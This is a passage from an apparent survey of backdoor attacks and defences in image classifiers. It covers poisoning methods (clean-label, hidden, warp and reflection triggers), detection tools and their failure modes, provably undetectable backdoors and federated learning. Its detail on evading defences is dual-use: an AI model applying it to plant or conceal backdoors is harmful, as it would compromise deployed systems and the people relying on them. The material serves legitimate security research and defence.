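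Chen and colleagues also pasted pictures of glasses onto faces. Their abstract reports a success rate above 90% with around 50 poisoned images. This holds for medium-sized purple sunglasses, which needed 57 images even when they were faint in training (α = 0.2) and fully visible only in use. Under the same conditions, 57 images with large black-framed glasses gave a success rate of 7%. The black frames needed about ten times as many images as the sunglasses. The researchers suggest this may be because sunglasses cover more of the face and are easier to learn.

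How easily a trigger can be planted also depends on how the victim trains the model. When the victim froze a clean pretrained face network and trained only its last layer, the cartoon needed 1,154 images to reach 93%, about five times as many as before. But for the random noise, 11 images were enough, fewer than before.

### Correct labels

All these attacks mislabel the poisoned images, and anyone who looks at the images can notice the error. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) showed that finding some of these images takes little effort. They hid 100 poisoned images in a training set of 50,000, trained a classifier on 1,024 clean examples, and used it to rank the whole set by how badly each image fitted its label. The 300 worst-fitting images included about 20 of the poisoned ones, while a random selection of 300 would contain fewer than one on average.

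In a clean-label attack, every altered image has a label that a human would call correct. If the target class is "bird", the attacker alters only pictures of birds. But just adding a sticker to them works poorly. In *BadNets*, the labels conflicted with the images, so the network had to detect the sticker to predict them. When a picture of a bird is labeled "bird", the network can predict the label from the bird alone and doesn't need to learn the sticker. Turner and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images in each of its ten classes. Even with the trigger on 25% of the target class, the ASR exceeded 50% for only one of the ten targets.

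Their solution was to make the bird harder to recognise before adding the trigger. One method uses a generative network, which turns a short list of numbers into a picture. The attacker finds the lists that reproduce a bird and, say, a horse, and generates a picture a fifth of the way from the bird to the horse. The other method, which worked better, computes an adversarial example:

x_adv = the image x′ that maximises L(x′, y), subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

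Here y is the correct label, L is the loss of a separate model that the attacker already has, and ε limits the size of the change. Turner and colleagues set ε to 300, with pixel values running from 0 to 255. This limit applies to the whole image at once, so a change spread evenly over the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture can alter each value by about 5 levels.

With 75 such images, or 0.15% of the training set, the ASR exceeded 50% for half of the target classes, and clean accuracy did not noticeably change. When the researchers removed the trigger from the poisoned images, the model's loss on them stayed high throughout training, so the model was relying on the trigger to classify them. When they used random noise instead of adversarial changes, a little noise helped the attack, but a lot ruined it. Their explanation is that heavy noise leaves nothing of the bird, so the model learns to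 use the trigger only when the image has no other useful features, and ordinary test images always have some.

Developers often crop and flip training images at random, which made a trigger in one corner almost useless. When Turner and colleagues put the pattern in all four corners, cropping and flipping made the attack stronger. They also faded the pattern until it changed pixel values by only 16 levels. This version needed at least 300 images. The attacker could still use the full-strength pattern on test images, which raised the ASR to nearly 100% wherever the faint pattern had an ASR above 20%.

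Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, left the pictures recognisable and spread a weak signal over the whole image. On handwritten digits they used a ramp, which makes the background slightly brighter from left to right. On German traffic signs they used a sine wave, which produces faint vertical stripes:

v(i, j) = Δ sin(2πjf / m)

Here v is the amount added to the pixel in row i and column j, m is the number of columns, Δ is the strength of the signal and f is the number of waves across the image. Barni and colleagues used f = 6 and, in training, Δ = 20.

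With the ramp on 30% of the target digit's training images, the ASR was between 49% and 73% for the four digits reported. Doubling the ramp's strength at test time raised it to between 77% and 88%. On traffic signs, the ASR ranged from 26% to 93%, depending on the target sign and the strength of the signal at test time. These traffic sign figures are averages over only the seven of 15 classes on which the attack worked best, so the rate over all signs must have been lower.

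The share of altered images can also be too large. If most pictures of the target class contain the signal, the network may rely on it and fail to learn what the class looks like. When Turner and colleagues poisoned every image of the target class, the model misclassified the whole class whenever the trigger was missing. The sine-wave attack, usually called SIG, is now included in BackdoorBench, a public benchmark for attacks and defences.

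### Hidden triggers

In both attacks, the poisoned images contain the trigger, so anyone who finds them may learn what it is. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash, 2020) describes an attack that keeps the trigger out of the training set.

Their victim downloads a pretrained network and retrains only the last layer. The frozen layers turn each image into a list of features, and the last layer learns a boundary between the classes in terms of these features. Suppose the attacker wants the model to label coffee pots as deerhounds when they have a certain coloured patch on them. The attacker takes a photograph t of a deerhound and one of a coffee pot, pastes the patch onto the coffee pot to get an image s̃, and looks for a new image z:

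minimise ‖f(z) − f(s̃)‖², subject to every pixel value of z being within ε of t

Here f stands for the frozen layers. The first part makes the features of z as close as possible to those of the coffee pot with the patch. The second keeps z within 16 levels (out of 255) of the deerhound photograph, so z looks like a deerhound to a person, and the attacker labels it as one. Training moves the boundary so that images with features like those of the patched coffee pot count as deerhounds. Real coffee pots with the patch then fall on the deerhound side too, although the model never saw the patch in training.

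A single poisoned image might work for only one coffee pot with the patch in one place, so Saha and colleagues computed 100 at a time. At each step they took new source images, put the patch in random positions, paired each poisoned image with a patched image that had similar features, and changed the poisoned image slightly to bring its features closer. This took about five minutes on one graphics card.

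In the main test, the victim trained two-class models for ten random pairs of ImageNet classes, with 100 poisoned images added to 800 clean ones in the target class. The patch covered less than 2% of the picture. Clean models correctly classified 98.7% of source images with the patch, and poisoned models only 43.7%, which is an ASR of 56%. This result is modest, because with two classes, a trigger that merely confused the model would also send about half of the images to the target class.

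Better evidence comes from a model with 20 classes, where the patch made the model classify 69% of images from one chosen class as the target class. When the patch had to work on images of every class, the ASR was 31%, compared with 5% by chance. In a 1,000-class model, 400 poisoned images gave an ASR of 36%, and 1,000 gave 63%.

The attack also depends on the layers staying frozen, because further training can change the features that the poisoned images match. A version that targeted an earlier layer had an ASR of 50% in the two-class test when the victim trained only the last layer, and 35% when the victim trained the last three.

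### What correct labels cost the attacker

The attack by Barni and colleagues, which keeps the correct labels, needs to alter 20% to 40% of the images in the target class. With ten digit classes, that is only 2% to 4% of the training set. They compare the 20% to 40% with 1% to 4% in an earlier attack with false labels, and say that an attack with correct labels needs to alter ten times as large a share of the images. But if the earlier figure is a share of the whole training set, which is how Abbasi and colleagues define poisoning rate, the two attacks alter about the same share.

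Turner and colleagues made a fairer comparison by testing both kinds of attack on the same data. A visible patch with false labels was very effective with 75 images. With correct labels, 75 images raised the ASR above 50% for only half of the target classes.

In a two-class test, Saha and colleagues found that a hidden trigger worked about as well as a visible one with false labels. With 100 poisoned images, the ASR was 56% for the hidden trigger and 58% for the visible one. With 400, it was 79% and 78%. But unlike the visible-trigger attacker, the hidden-trigger attacker needs the same frozen network that the victim uses in order to compute the poisoned images.

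Abbasi and colleagues report that Narcissus, a newer clean-label attack, achieves high success at very small poisoning rates, but that such methods typically need elaborate optimisation, knowledge of the model or substitute data. *Checkerboard* (2026) also criticises these requirements and proposes a trigger that the attacker can compute from a formula, without training anything or seeing the data. It reports better results than earlier clean-label attacks that keep their changes below a fixed size. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) uses an image generator, Stable Diffusion, to target developers who enlarge their training sets with generated pictures. It plants the trigger in the generator's internal representation of the image rather than in the pixels.

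### Reflections and warps

A stripe or a coloured square looks out of place in a photograph even if its label is correct. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Reflection Backdoor*, used reflections instead, like those in a photograph taken through a window. Their attack, Refool, adds a second picture to the first:

x_adv = x + x_R ⊗ k

Here x is the original image, x_R is the picture to reflect, and ⊗ k applies a filter that makes x_R look like a reflection. One version only dims the picture. Another blurs it, as if the reflected object were out of focus. The third produces two shifted copies, as thick glass does.

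Liu and colleagues took the reflected pictures from a public dataset unrelated to the victim's. Some reflections work better than others, so they added 200 to training images, trained a test model, counted how many other images each reflection moved into the target class, kept the best and repeated the process. The chosen reflections also worked on other datasets. Across five datasets, the attack success rate was at least 75%, and clean accuracy hardly changed. The poisoned images were all correctly labelled and made up less than 3.3% of the training images.

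In *WaNet*, Nguyen and Tran (2021) use a slight warp as the trigger, moving the image's contents as if it were printed on a rubber sheet and stretched unevenly, without adding anything to it. They lay a four-by-four grid over the image, choose a random shift for each grid point, and scale the shifts to an average of half a pixel in each direction. They then interpolate smoothly between the grid points to warp the rest of the image, and use the same warp on every image. They avoid simple tilts and stretches because a change of camera position has the same effect, so ordinary photographs would contain the trigger by accident.

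In this attack, the attacker controls the training. About 10% of the training images get the warp and the target label. Another 20% get a different warp and keep their correct labels, so that the network learns to respond to one warp and ignore others. Without this second group, the network tended to learn small pixel-level traces of the warping instead of the warp itself. The attack success rate was between 98.8% and 99.9% on four datasets, including CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs.

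Nguyen and Tran also tested whether people could tell altered images from genuine ones. People were wrong about 28% of the time with WaNet, compared with 3% to 8% for four earlier attacks. Guessing would give an error rate of 50%, so "imperceptible" in the paper's title is too strong, although WaNet was much harder to spot than the others. The results also cast doubt on the earlier papers' claims about stealth. People mistook only 2.3% of the images with Refool reflections and 2.7% of those with sine waves for genuine ones, compared with 8.7% for an ordinary patch. Someone looking for altered images is more careful than someone skimming a training set, so a real inspector would probably notice fewer of them than the participants did.

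### Triggers that differ from image to image

Refool's reflections vary, but the attacker can put any of the chosen ones on any image. With sample-specific triggers, the attacker makes each trigger for a particular image. Abbasi and colleagues describe two ways of making them.

The Input-Aware Dynamic attack, published in 2020, trains a generator network g that takes an image and returns a trigger for it. The attacker trains the classifier F to respond to a trigger only on the image it belongs to:

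F(x with trigger g(x)) = t, but F(x with trigger g(x′)) = y

Here t is the target class, y is the correct label of x, and x′ is any other image. The other method borrows from steganography, using a network to hide a short string of bits in each image as noise too faint to see. The attacker chooses the string, but the noise that carries it is different for every image.

In sample-specific attacks, the trigger is better described as a rule for changing images than as a pattern. WaNet is an intermediate case because the attacker can apply the same warp to a face and a lorry, but the resulting pixel changes differ, and copying them from one image to the other would achieve nothing. Many defences try to detect backdoors by searching for a single pattern that works on every image, but a sample-specific backdoor has no such pattern. These triggers are also less convenient to use, because an attacker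 cannot print one on a sticker in advance and needs digital access to each image before the model receives it.

### Semantic triggers and learned biases

A semantic trigger is a feature already in the scene, such as a car's colour. Abbasi and colleagues also list clothing, accessories, background objects and things that tend to appear together. Glasses are harder to classify. They are a meaningful object, but pasting them onto a face with software is still an edit. If the attacker wears them, the image needs no edit, but someone still has to put them on. A car's colour requires neither step, so a driver who has never heard of the attack can set off the backdoor.

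A trigger that is common in ordinary images lowers clean accuracy, which limits the features an attacker can use. If the trigger is sunglasses, and 4% of ordinary portraits show people in sunglasses, a backdoor that always works lowers clean accuracy by nearly 4 percentage points, which a user may well notice. The attacker needs a feature that is rare in the test set but that they can produce when they want it.

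A specific version of a common object can serve as a trigger. Chen and colleagues' poisoned models learned to recognise one particular pair of glasses. In tests, faces with other sunglasses and reading glasses did not activate the backdoor.

A model can also learn such an association without an attacker, as the ship classifier did with an agency's logo. If an attacker had planted the same photographs, training would have produced the same model, so whether the logo is a trigger or a learned bias depends on how the photographs got into the training set.

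According to Abbasi and colleagues, Wenger and co-authors (2022) developed a way to search large image collections for physical objects that already appear alongside others and could serve as triggers. An attacker who labels the data could choose such an object and mislabel the pictures that contain it, without altering the images. This is still a backdoor, because the attacker trained the behaviour into the model. Someone who only finds and exploits a bias in a finished model has not planted a backdoor, even if the effect is the same.

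A tester can check whether a model relies on a feature by adding or removing it, leaving the rest of the image unchanged, and seeing whether the model's answer changes. This works for both triggers and biases, but the tester cannot tell from the result which one the feature is. The tester might be able to tell from records of where the images and labels came from, which Abbasi and colleagues recommend keeping.

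### Physical objects as triggers

An object's appearance in a photograph changes with distance, angle and lighting, so a trigger that works when software adds it to an image may fail as a physical object. *BadNets* tested this with one photograph of a Post-it note on a stop sign. Chen and colleagues photographed five people from five angles in each of two pairs of glasses, black sunglasses and red-framed reading glasses.

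Poisoning with edited pictures alone was not enough. For an attack using one person's face, Chen and colleagues added 20 real photographs of the other four people wearing the glasses to the training set, along with up to 180 edited pictures. The training set therefore contained no pictures of the attacker's own face.

With the sunglasses, two of the five people reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 100% after 40 poisoned images in total. The other three stayed below 100% even after 200. The reading glasses worked less well, but with 80 poisoned images everyone reached at least 20%. Each person had only five photographs in each pair of glasses, so 20% means that one photograph worked. One good angle may be enough to get past a face scanner that allows several attempts. But five photographs per person are too few to estimate how often the attack would succeed.

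Abbasi and colleagues summarise later tests by Wenger and co-authors (2021) and others that used sunglasses, stickers, T-shirts and Post-it notes as triggers. These physical triggers were highly effective under many conditions, but the results depended on the object's position, the camera's viewpoint and the image quality. Some later attacks train the model with triggers of different sizes and with simulated noise to make them more reliable.

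The survey also finds that the harder a trigger is to see, the more easily physical changes or heavy image processing tend to destroy it. WaNet seems to be an exception, because its ASR stayed near 100% when Nguyen and Tran displayed warped images on a screen and photographed them. But software had warped those images beforehand, so the test shows that the warp survives a camera but doesn't show that an attacker could apply it to a real street sign.

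## Finding and removing a backdoor

Researchers have built many tools for finding and removing backdoors. Which of them a defender can use depends on what the defender has. A developer who has not yet trained the model has the images and labels. Someone who downloads a finished model may have only the weights and a few clean images, and the operator of a running system sees one input after another. They face different questions:

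- Is this training set poisoned?
- Is this model backdoored?
- Does this input carry a trigger?
- Is the backdoor gone?

Answering one of these questions rarely answers another. For example, a filter can reject every input that contains a trigger while leaving the backdoor in the model, and retraining can remove a backdoor without anyone learning that it was there.

### Why triggers leave traces

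Many defences rely on the fact that models often learn a trigger faster than ordinary features, and that a small number of neurons often respond to it.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorBench*, tested the first by tracking the training loss on clean and poisoned CIFAR-10 images separately. With blended pictures and sine waves as triggers, the loss on poisoned images usually fell much faster, and a higher poisoning rate or a stronger trigger widened the gap. They attribute the gap to poisoned images all pushing the weights towards the same class, while clean images push them towards ten.

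The small patches used in *BadNets*, the oldest attack in the field, were an exception. The models learned these triggers more slowly than the ordinary classes, although the final ASR was high. Wu and his co-authors suspect that random changes to the training images, such as cropping, often damage a small patch. A defence that looks for suspiciously fast learning may therefore miss *BadNets*.

The second regularity concerns the trigger neurons that Gu and colleagues found in their traffic-sign networks. To measure this pattern more generally, Wu and colleagues fed each model equal numbers of clean and poisoned images, then calculated what share of the images that activated each neuron most were poisoned. The highest share in a layer shows how closely any single neuron there follows the trigger. Models with a higher ASR had higher values. But in VGG19, an older type of CNN, the values varied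 widely and were sometimes very low even in the last layers, so not every backdoor has a clear trigger neuron.

An attacker who poisons few images or uses a faint trigger weakens the first trace. Other designs cause trouble for particular methods.

### Is the training set poisoned?

*BadNets* puts stop signs with stickers among the speed-limit signs. A trained network gives both the same label, but for different reasons: it recognises one as a speed-limit sign and the other as a stop sign with a sticker. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, look for this difference inside the network:

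1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. Run every training image through it and record the activations of the last hidden layer.
3. Group the images by label and compress each image's activations to ten numbers.
4. Split each group into two clusters.
5. Decide whether one of the clusters is poisoned.

On handwritten digits with 10% poisoned data, the split sorted 99.97% of images correctly. Clustering the raw pixels sorted only 58.6% correctly, so the method needs the features that the network learns.

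The algorithm in step 4 always produces two clusters, even in a clean class, so step 5 has to determine whether the class is poisoned. Cluster sizes don't always distinguish the two cases. A clean class should split roughly in half, but some clean digit classes split 70 to 30, as did a class of warning signs in which 30% of the images were poisoned. The silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters fit the data, can also fail. The poisoned warning signs scored 0.09, lower than some clean classes.

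A slower test worked on every class tried. The defender trains a new network without the suspect cluster and uses it to classify the images in that cluster. The score is the number of images that get the same label they had in the training data, divided by the number that get the most common other label. Clean clusters scored at least 3.5 and poisoned ones at most 0.13. The test also shows which class the poisoned images came from, so the defender can correct their labels and continue training.

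In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) also start from the features of a trained network, but look for outliers instead of clusters. For each label, they find the direction in which the features vary most and score each image by its squared distance from the average along that direction. They then remove the images with the highest scores and retrain the network from scratch.

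This works because poisoned images stretch the class in one direction. Suppose a share ε of the images with some label are poisoned, and the average features of clean and poisoned images lie a distance d apart. Along the line between the two averages, the variance of the whole class is

(1 − ε) × clean variance + ε × poisoned variance + ε(1 − ε)d²

The last term exists only because there are two groups. If it is large enough, the direction of greatest variation points roughly from one group to the other, and the poisoned images get high scores. Tran and his co-authors prove that the groups are separable when d² is at least 6σ²/ε, where σ² is the largest variance of either group in any direction. This condition requires the averages to be about 11σ apart when 5% of the images are poisoned, and about 24σ apart when 1% are. The method can work below this threshold, but the proof doesn't guarantee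 it.

In the main tests on CIFAR-10, adding 250 poisoned images to a class of 5,000 gave an ASR between 74% and 99.8%. After one round of removal and retraining, the ASR was within one percentage point of a clean model's. In the worst case, 57 of the 250 images remained, too few to bring the backdoor back.

Spectral signatures don't show whether a training set is poisoned. The defender has to guess the largest number of images an attacker could have added, and the algorithm removes one and a half times that number from every class, poisoned or not. With a guess of 250 and ten classes, it discards 3,750 images, at least 3,500 of them clean. In these tests, discarding these images had little effect on accuracy.

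Both methods assume that poisoned images have different features from the rest of their class. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues considered an attacker who designs poisoned images to produce the same activations as the target class, but doubted that such a backdoor would work on new images. A year later, the hidden-trigger attack did almost exactly this, although only against a victim who kept most of a known network frozen. When Saha and colleagues tested spectral signatures on this attack, they even specified which class was poisoned. The defence flagged 135 images per test, but in most tests none of the 100 poisoned images was among them. Choosing 135 images at random from the class of about 900 would have caught around 15. The poisoned images must have been closer to the average than typical clean ones.

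Subtle triggers can also be hard to detect. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that the features of clean and poisoned CIFAR-10 images separate poorly when the trigger is a single pixel. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) describes a search for triggers that work on models nobody has poisoned. Silhouette scores could not distinguish sets of images with these triggers from clean sets.

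### Is the model backdoored?

Someone who downloads a model usually has no training set to inspect. Neural Cleanse, which Wang and co-authors published in 2019, tries to reconstruct the trigger from the model itself. For each class t, it searches for a mask m and a pattern Δ that send clean images into that class:

minimise the average of L(F(x(1 − m) + Δm), t) + λ × (sum of the entries of m)

The first part rewards patterns that make the model F output t. The second penalises large masks, and λ sets the balance between them. The search always finds a pattern, because a large enough adversarial patch can make even a clean model assign images to almost any class. The defender therefore compares the patterns' sizes. If nine classes need a pattern that covers much of the image and the tenth needs only a few pixels, the tenth is probably the target of a backdoor. The defender can then train the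 model to ignore the reconstructed pattern by adding it to clean images and keeping their correct labels.

The formula assumes that one small patch works on images of every class. In the all-to-all attack from *BadNets*, no pattern sends every digit to one class, so the search has no single target to find. A class-specific trigger causes a similar problem because it has no effect on most of the images in the search. The formula also doesn't cover warps, and Xie, Qi and colleagues (2023) report in *BaDExpert* that methods of this kind frequently fail on triggers that transform the whole image. Abbasi and colleagues find that these methods work on reusable patches but struggle with sample-specific triggers. A clean result therefore means only that the model probably has no backdoor with a small, reusable patch.

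### Does this input carry a trigger?

An operator can also check each input as it arrives, without changing the model. STRIP blends the incoming image with several clean images, one at a time, and compares the model's predictions. A clean picture of a dog, blended in turn with pictures of a lorry, a frog and a ship, should produce varied and uncertain predictions. If the dog picture carries a trigger that survives the blending, the model keeps predicting the target class.

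STRIP measures uncertainty by entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the probability the model gives to each class. With ten classes and logarithms to base 2, a model that assigns equal probability to all of them has an entropy of 3.3, and one that puts 99% on a single class has an entropy of about 0.1. The filter rejects inputs whose average entropy is unusually low.

This works only if the trigger still determines the model's output after the operator mixes in other content. A patch can do that, but blending makes a faint overlay even fainter and may also disrupt a trigger made for one particular image.

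Xie and colleagues filter out triggered inputs without making assumptions about the trigger's shape. They copy the model and train the copy briefly on a few clean images with deliberately wrong labels. The copy soon loses its accuracy on ordinary images but still responds to the trigger. If the copy and the original give an input the same label, the backdoor probably produced it. A second copy, trained on correct labels, tends to lose some of the backdoor instead. The filter compares the two copies' confidence in the original model's answer. Against WaNet's warping triggers on CIFAR-10, it caught more than 97% of triggered inputs and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of clean ones.

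Figures like these say little about how far to trust an alarm, because triggered inputs are likely to be rare. Suppose a filter catches 95% of triggered inputs and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones, and 1 input in 1,000 carries a trigger. Out of 100,000 inputs:

| | Inputs | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| With a trigger | 100 | 95 |
| Clean | 99,900 | 4,995 |
| Total | 100,000 | 5,090 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms, about 1.9%, are correct. If a filter caught 97% of attacks and wrongly flagged 1% of clean inputs, about 9% of its alarms would be correct. For half its alarms to be correct, it could flag only about 1 in 1,000 clean inputs.

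Even if a second filter has the same 95% and 5% rates and makes its mistakes independently of the first, only about 27% of their joint alarms are correct. In practice, an odd-looking image may well confuse both. A photo website can send flagged images to a person for review, but a car that wrongly flags one clean frame in twenty needs a sensible fallback while it is driving.

### Is the backdoor gone?

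Fine-pruning applies the second regularity directly. The defender runs trusted clean images through the model and removes neurons, starting with the least active, until accuracy on those images has fallen by a set amount. The defender then trains the remaining network on clean data. The method assumes that the neurons that respond to the trigger are inactive on ordinary images. If those neurons also help to recognise ordinary objects, the defender cannot remove them without losing accuracy. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues object that the method lowers accuracy in any case, and that trusted images are expensive to collect.

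Anti-backdoor learning (ABL) uses the first regularity and needs no trusted images. The defender trains briefly on the suspect data, then sets aside the images with the lowest loss, on the theory that images learned so quickly are probably poisoned. Later the defender trains the model to do badly on this set, which should break the link between trigger and target class. This step cannot remove the backdoor if the set contains no poisoned images. When Wu and colleagues ran ABL against the clean-label attack of Turner and co-authors, none of the 500 images it set aside was poisoned at a poisoning rate of 5%, but all 500 were at 10%.

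Researchers can check whether such a repair worked because they chose the trigger and can measure the ASR before and after. A real defender usually doesn't know the trigger, which is a problem because many of these methods depend heavily on their settings. In *BackdoorBench*, changing how many neurons a pruning method removed very strongly affected both ASR and clean accuracy. A researcher can try several values and report the best, but a defender who can measure only clean accuracy can't tell which value removed the backdoor.

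A model with a low ASR for one version of a trigger may still respond to other versions. Wu and colleagues moved the *BadNets* patch on CIFAR-10 and found that a model backdoored with the patch in one top corner also responded to it in the other top corner, but not at the bottom. Since faint triggers often work better at greater strength, a defender who recovers one from the training data should also test the repaired model with a stronger version.

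The ASR also falls if the model gives triggered images some other wrong label. This matters for a stop sign with a sticker, which the repaired model needs to label "stop", not just something other than "speed limit". *BackdoorBench* therefore also reports robust accuracy, the share of triggered images that the model classifies correctly. Defences restored the correct label less reliably on datasets with more classes.

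### Comparing defences under one protocol

New defences often come with tests against only a few attacks on one or two datasets. To compare them fairly, Wu and colleagues ran 12 attacks against 16 defences at poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10%, using four datasets, three CNNs and a vision transformer. The July 2024 edition reports 11,492 combinations. They summarise each result in a single score:

(fall in ASR − fall in clean accuracy + 1) / 2

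A rise counts as a fall of zero. The score runs from 0 to 1, but a defence that does nothing gets 0.5. One that lowers the ASR by 90 points and clean accuracy by 20 gets 0.85.

Most defences removed *BadNets* easily. The blended-picture attack, also from 2017, resisted most defences on all four datasets. If a paper reports success against *BadNets* alone, its defence has therefore passed only the easiest test. Most defences scored much lower on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, than on the three smaller datasets. Even Tiny ImageNet's images are only 64 by 64 pixels, so results on full-size photographs could differ again.

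A higher poisoning rate did not always help the attacker. Against methods that filter out poisoned images, including activation clustering and spectral signatures, the ASR mostly rose with the rate, probably because more poisoned images got past the filter. Against fine-tuning, fine-pruning and Neural Cleanse, the ASR first rose and then fell sharply. Wu and colleagues suggest that heavy poisoning makes the model fit clean data less well, so further training on clean images changes the weights more. In their example, which uses the same clean-label attack as their test of ABL, the model classified 99% of clean images correctly before the defence at a poisoning rate of 5%, but only 92% at 10%.

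That example may not be typical. CIFAR-10 has ten equal classes, so if the rates refer to the whole training set, a clean-label attack at 10% alters every image in the target class. Turner and colleagues found that a model trained this way misclassifies images of that class whenever the trigger is missing, which would explain most of the drop to 92%. Altering the whole class would also make the poisoned images unusually easy for ABL to pick out. An attack with false labels at the same rate leaves thousands of clean images in the target class.

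Any ranking of defences is unlikely to last. Wu and colleagues describe a rapid arms race in which each new method relies on an assumption that its opponents soon break. An attacker who knows which trace a defence looks for can try to train a backdoor that does not leave it. Tests against such attackers are more informative than a high score on old attacks. Xie and colleagues ran seven such tests and report that their filter performed well.

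### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

Cryptography offers a way to study whether attackers and defenders must keep outdoing each other indefinitely. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider an outside trainer who returns a classifier and keeps a secret key. With the key, the trainer can slightly change any input so that the classifier gives a different answer. They call the backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the classifier from an honestly trained one.

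Their first construction uses digital signatures. A secret key produces signatures, and a public key lets anyone check them. The trainer adds a part to the network that treats each input as a message with a signature attached and overrides the normal answer if the signature is valid. To use the backdoor on a photograph, the attacker could write a valid signature into the lowest bits of some pixels. Anyone without the secret key has to forge a signature to find an input on which the backdoored and original models differ. The proof assumes, as most cryptographers believe, that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse.

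This construction works on any classifier, but it hides the backdoor only from people who query the model. Like the combined network that Gu and colleagues imagined, it has an extra part, which someone examining the network may notice.

The second construction withstands full inspection of the weights and training data. It applies to random Fourier features, where the first layer's weights are random and fixed, and only the output layer learns. The attacker runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data but draws the random weights from a distribution with a secret direction in it. Adding a secret vector to any input then flips the sign of every feature, which flips the answer. Distinguishing these weights from ordinary random numbers is as hard as certain lattice problems, which cryptographers also use to design encryption expected to resist quantum computers. No efficient test, including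 spectral signatures, can detect the backdoor unless it can solve those problems. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for another kind of network with one hidden layer.

These results are narrower than the word "undetectable" suggests. Modern image models have many layers, all of which are trained, and the 2022 paper leaves open whether the second kind of backdoor would survive such training. Anyone who has the same image with and without the trigger can subtract one from the other and use the difference on any input. The attacker must also control the training, or at least its random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that backdoors planted by poisoned data would probably be detectable.

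Later work tries to remove the first limit. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the proof needs weights from a known random distribution, which a pre-trained model does not have. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) claims a method for planting provably undetectable backdoors in pre-trained image classifiers, and *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) studies statistical rather than computational undetectability.

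### Removal without detection

A defender may not need to detect a backdoor in order to stop it. The 2022 paper discusses three options:

- The trainer can prove cryptographically that they ran the agreed algorithm. The proof has to cover the random numbers too, or the client has to supply them. It also costs the trainer much more work, and does not help a client who relies on the trainer to choose the method.
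- The client can train the model a little further. But for any network, an attacker can build one of similar size that computes the same function and does not change at all under this kind of training.
- The client can add random noise to each input several times and average the answers. This stops triggers that change the image by less than the noise does. An attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger trigger, and too much noise ruins accuracy.

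Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, are more sceptical of noise as a defence. An attacker who wants one input misclassified can also corrupt the model's outputs on everything near it, so averaging those outputs still gives the wrong result. They instead avoid running the model on that input or its neighbours.

They illustrate the idea with a program that adds numbers modulo n but is wrong on 15% of inputs. To find 7 + 5 modulo 10, the user draws a random number, say 4, and uses the program to compute 7 + 4, which is 1, then 5 − 4, which is also 1, and finally 1 + 1. This gives the correct answer, 2, without running the program on 7 + 5. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the majority answer makes an error very unlikely, whichever inputs the program gets wrong.

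This works only if the answer to one question follows from the answers to random others. The 2024 paper proves that a defender can remove backdoors this way when the true labels are close to a linear function, a polynomial or certain simple Boolean functions. Nobody has such a formula for recognizing a stop sign from the pixels of a photograph. The researchers call their results preliminary evidence that the approach could one day work on real models.

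Defenders have better prospects against an attacker who only supplies poisoned data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that such an attacker cannot hide the rule for what counts as a trigger in the way a cryptographic key is hidden. If a model can learn the rule from some number of labelled examples, a defender with as many examples can learn it by running the same training. If the rule is too hard for the model to learn, the attack fails. The experiments use language models, but the proof does not depend on the type of network.

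The proof assumes that the training inputs follow the same distribution as the inputs on which the backdoor has to work, so it does not cover hidden triggers or triggers that are faint in training and strong in use. It also covers only the reconstruction of the rule, and assumes that the defender has a supply of inputs already sorted into triggered and clean. A defender who has never seen the trigger in use has to find those examples first.

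## Model replacement in federated learning

An attacker who only supplies data relies on someone else's training to turn that data into a backdoor. In federated learning, a participant does part of the training and sends the server changes to the model's weights. The server adds these changes to the shared model without seeing how the participant computed them, so an attacker who participates can alter the weights directly.

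### A round of federated learning

*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) proposed federated learning as a way to train models on the data in people's phones. Photographs and typed text are useful for training, but they are often private and may be too large to upload, so federated learning leaves them on the phones. The main constraint is communication, and the method needed 10 to 100 times fewer communication rounds than synchronised stochastic gradient descent, an older method of distributed training.

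A round has four steps:

1. The server picks m of the n participants at random and sends them the current shared model, G.
2. Each of them trains G on their own data, which gives a local model, L.
3. Each sends back an update, the difference L − G.
4. The server adds up the m updates, multiplies the sum by η/n and adds the result to G.

As a formula, with G′ for the new shared model:

G′ = G + (η/n) Σ(L − G)

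G and L are long lists of weights, and the rule applies to each weight separately. The server's learning rate, η (eta), determines how far the shared model moves in one round. If η = n/m, the new shared model is the average of the local models. For their image classifier, Bagdasaryan and colleagues used 100 participants, 10 per round, and η = 1, so the shared model moved a tenth of the way towards that average each round.

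Participants' data can differ a lot. One person's phone may hold mostly pictures of cats and another's mostly pictures of cars, so a local model often does badly on other kinds of images. Averaging the local models evens out these differences.

### Why one participant's poisoned data has little effect

Suppose one participant stamps a trigger on some of their images, gives them false labels as in *BadNets*, and otherwise follows the rules. Their local model learns the backdoor, but the server multiplies their update by η/n, or 1/100.

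Suppose a weight in the shared model is 2.0 and the attacker's training moves it to 2.5. Averaging 100 updates gives a new shared value of 2.0 + 0.5/100 = 2.005 if the other updates cancel out. Every other weight also makes only 1% of the change that the backdoor needs. In the next round, the honest participants train on images without the trigger, which may undo even this small change.

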